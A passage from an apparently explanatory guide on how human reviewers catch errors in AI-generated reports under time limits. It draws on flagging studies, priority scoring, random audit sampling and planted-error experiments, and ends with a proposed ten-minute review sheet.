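Manoj and colleagues did better in their simulation by combining three signals: physical laws, disagreement between sources, and the predictions of a model trained on the whole database. With 15% of the values wrong, the tenth ranked most suspicious contained 64% of the errors. They warn against expecting the same percentages elsewhere. Company reports also have fewer laws to test figures against, though totals must add up.

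Both studies found that flagging often missed errors that looked plausible or that the model repeated. In the simulation, the software flagged every error of unit or scale but only 55% of the values attached to the wrong material, because these still looked plausible. Wang looked separately at confident errors, where a model gave the same wrong answer in eight further attempts. The rankings based on the model's outputs put only 7% to 25% of these in the first fifth of the list. For Llama 3.1, the shares were 7% and 11%, below the 20% expected from picking at random. Castell's $412 million is a confident error.

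*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers for review by combining risk and consequence. It multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easy it is to correct, then divides by the effort of reviewing it. On a benchmark where 360 of 720 answers were wrong, the paper compared this ranking with one based on risk alone, allowing time to review 20% of the answers. Nearly every answer reviewed under either ranking was wrong, but the combined ranking left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for risk alone.

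The improvement came from favouring errors that software could correct automatically. The reviewed set contained nearly all the altered numbers and none of the claims that overstated their scope, and weighted by severity, more harm remained than with risk alone. Park and colleagues also chose the scores for impact and ease of correction themselves, and no people took part. A reviewer who can send a figure back doesn't need to correct it, so ease of correction can probably be left out:

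priority = chance of being wrong × cost if wrong / time to check

With some invented estimates, the example report would give

| Figure | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Time to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castell Freight, revenue | 4% | 600 min | 20 s | 72 |
| Freight companies, employees | 10% | 300 min | 1 min | 30 |
| Orland Packaging, customer retention | 14% | 120 min | 2 min | 8 |
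| Halden Foods, employees | 4% | 10 min | 20 s | 1 |

Orland's retention rate would come first if the figures were ranked by risk alone, and Castell's revenue would tie for last. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but rating them "high", "medium" or "low" would give much the same order.

Some of the checks should still be on randomly chosen unflagged figures, because checking only flagged figures reveals the software's false alarms but not the errors it misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) analyses this kind of audit, in which people inspect a random sample of what a machine has set aside. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the example report's 53 unflagged figures are wrong, a reviewer needs to check 13 at random and find no errors. To be equally confident that fewer than two are wrong, the reviewer needs to check 41 and find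 no errors.

A small random sample can show that a report has many errors, but it will rarely find the errors in a report that has only a few. Software should draw the sample, because a person asked to pick figures "at random" may well choose ones that are easy to look up.

### Planted errors

Planting errors is another way to find out how many a reviewer misses. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags and immediately tells the screener that the threat was artificial. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners at airports with such a system detected more threats than those at airports without one, though the detailed performance data are secret.

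The article's own experiments tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and showed them where it was after each answer. The others got the extra screens in one batch, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts with the extra screens than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

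In the second experiment, 160 students searched for two targets, T and O. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more its detection improved. Detection didn't improve for a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often and didn't inspect more shapes overall, which may explain the result.

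In the fourth, with 81 students, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planted targets helped even without feedback, but only for the frequent letter.

Letters on a screen are far simpler than figures in a report, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Reviewers may still favour the kinds of error that were planted. Someone trained on misplaced decimal points might become better at spotting those and no better at noticing that a revenue figure is from the wrong year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly notes that planted errors test detection of the planted kinds, "not of errors no one thought to seed". A fair set of planted errors would include fabricated, misattributed and wrongly derived figures, as well as missing conditions.

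Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) is a benchmark with 100 errors in ten papers. The first set of errors was so basic that AI models found them easily, and making harder ones required deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Misattributed figures are easier to make, since software can swap a number for its neighbour in the same table row.

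Planted errors also take up the reviewer's time. In the first experiment, the planted screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to as much as 25%. To reach 25% in the example report, software would have to plant 12 errors. A reviewer who checked 30 figures at random would come across six of them on average, and checking those six would take two of the ten minutes.

The worst outcome would be a planted error that reaches the client. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on scientific papers, offers part of a safe procedure. The researchers kept a clean copy of each paper, planted errors only in other copies, and accepted an edit only if it passed an automatic check. For a report that someone will publish, the procedure needs more steps:

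1. Software locks the original and plants errors only in a review copy, keeping a list of every change.
2. It plants them only in figures that someone has already checked, because a planted error could otherwise hide a real one.
3. It applies the reviewer's genuine corrections to the original, figure by figure. Nobody ever edits the review copy into a final version.
4. It compares the final version with the original and blocks publication if any figure has changed without a recorded correction.
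5. It shows the reviewer every planted error at the end, so that they don't remember a wrong number and repeat it in a meeting.

Searching the final version for the planted numbers would not be enough, since a planted "412" may be a correct figure elsewhere.

Planting errors isn't worth the trouble for a single ten-minute review. In breast screening, it did no better than having a second person look at each case. It makes more sense for an organisation that approves reports every week, and if the errors are planted in a practice report that will never be published, nobody has to remove them afterwards. One session can't measure a reviewer's skill, because someone who finds three of five planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

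### A ten-minute review sheet

The following sheet for the example report is an untested proposal. It relies on software to put a source passage beside each figure that has one, mark the figures that don't, run the automatic checks and draw the random sample. At 20 seconds each, the 24 checks leave two minutes for reading and deciding. The split between flagged, important and random figures is a judgement.

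The sheet should expose Orland's invented retention rate, because the figure has no source passage. It exposes the other two errors only if the reviewer counts Castell's revenue and the freight total as important. If Castell's revenue were left to the random sample, the reviewer would have only a 20% chance of checking it.

| Minutes | What to do | Checks | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|---|---|
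| 0–1 | Read how many figures have no source passage or failed an automatic check. Look for numbers that appear twice. | – | 5,200 appears twice in the freight total |
| 1–3 | Check the flagged figures. Send back any without a source passage instead of searching for one. | 6 | Orland Packaging's 94% has no source |
| 3–6 | Check the figures the client will act on. Compare the company, measure, period and unit before the number. For a total, count the inputs. | 9 | Castell Freight's $412 million is from 2024. The freight total has ten inputs for nine companies. |
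| 6–9 | Check the figures that software picked at random from the other 45. | 9 | All correct |
| 9–10 | Return the wrong figures and complete the sign-off. | – | Three figures to correct |

- If a random figure is wrong, don't approve the report. Ask for time to check all 60 figures, which takes about 20 minutes.
- If the time runs out, record the remaining figures as unchecked.
- After the agent has made the corrections, check every figure that changed.

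Sign-off: "24 of 60 figures checked, 3 wrong and returned, 36 not checked."
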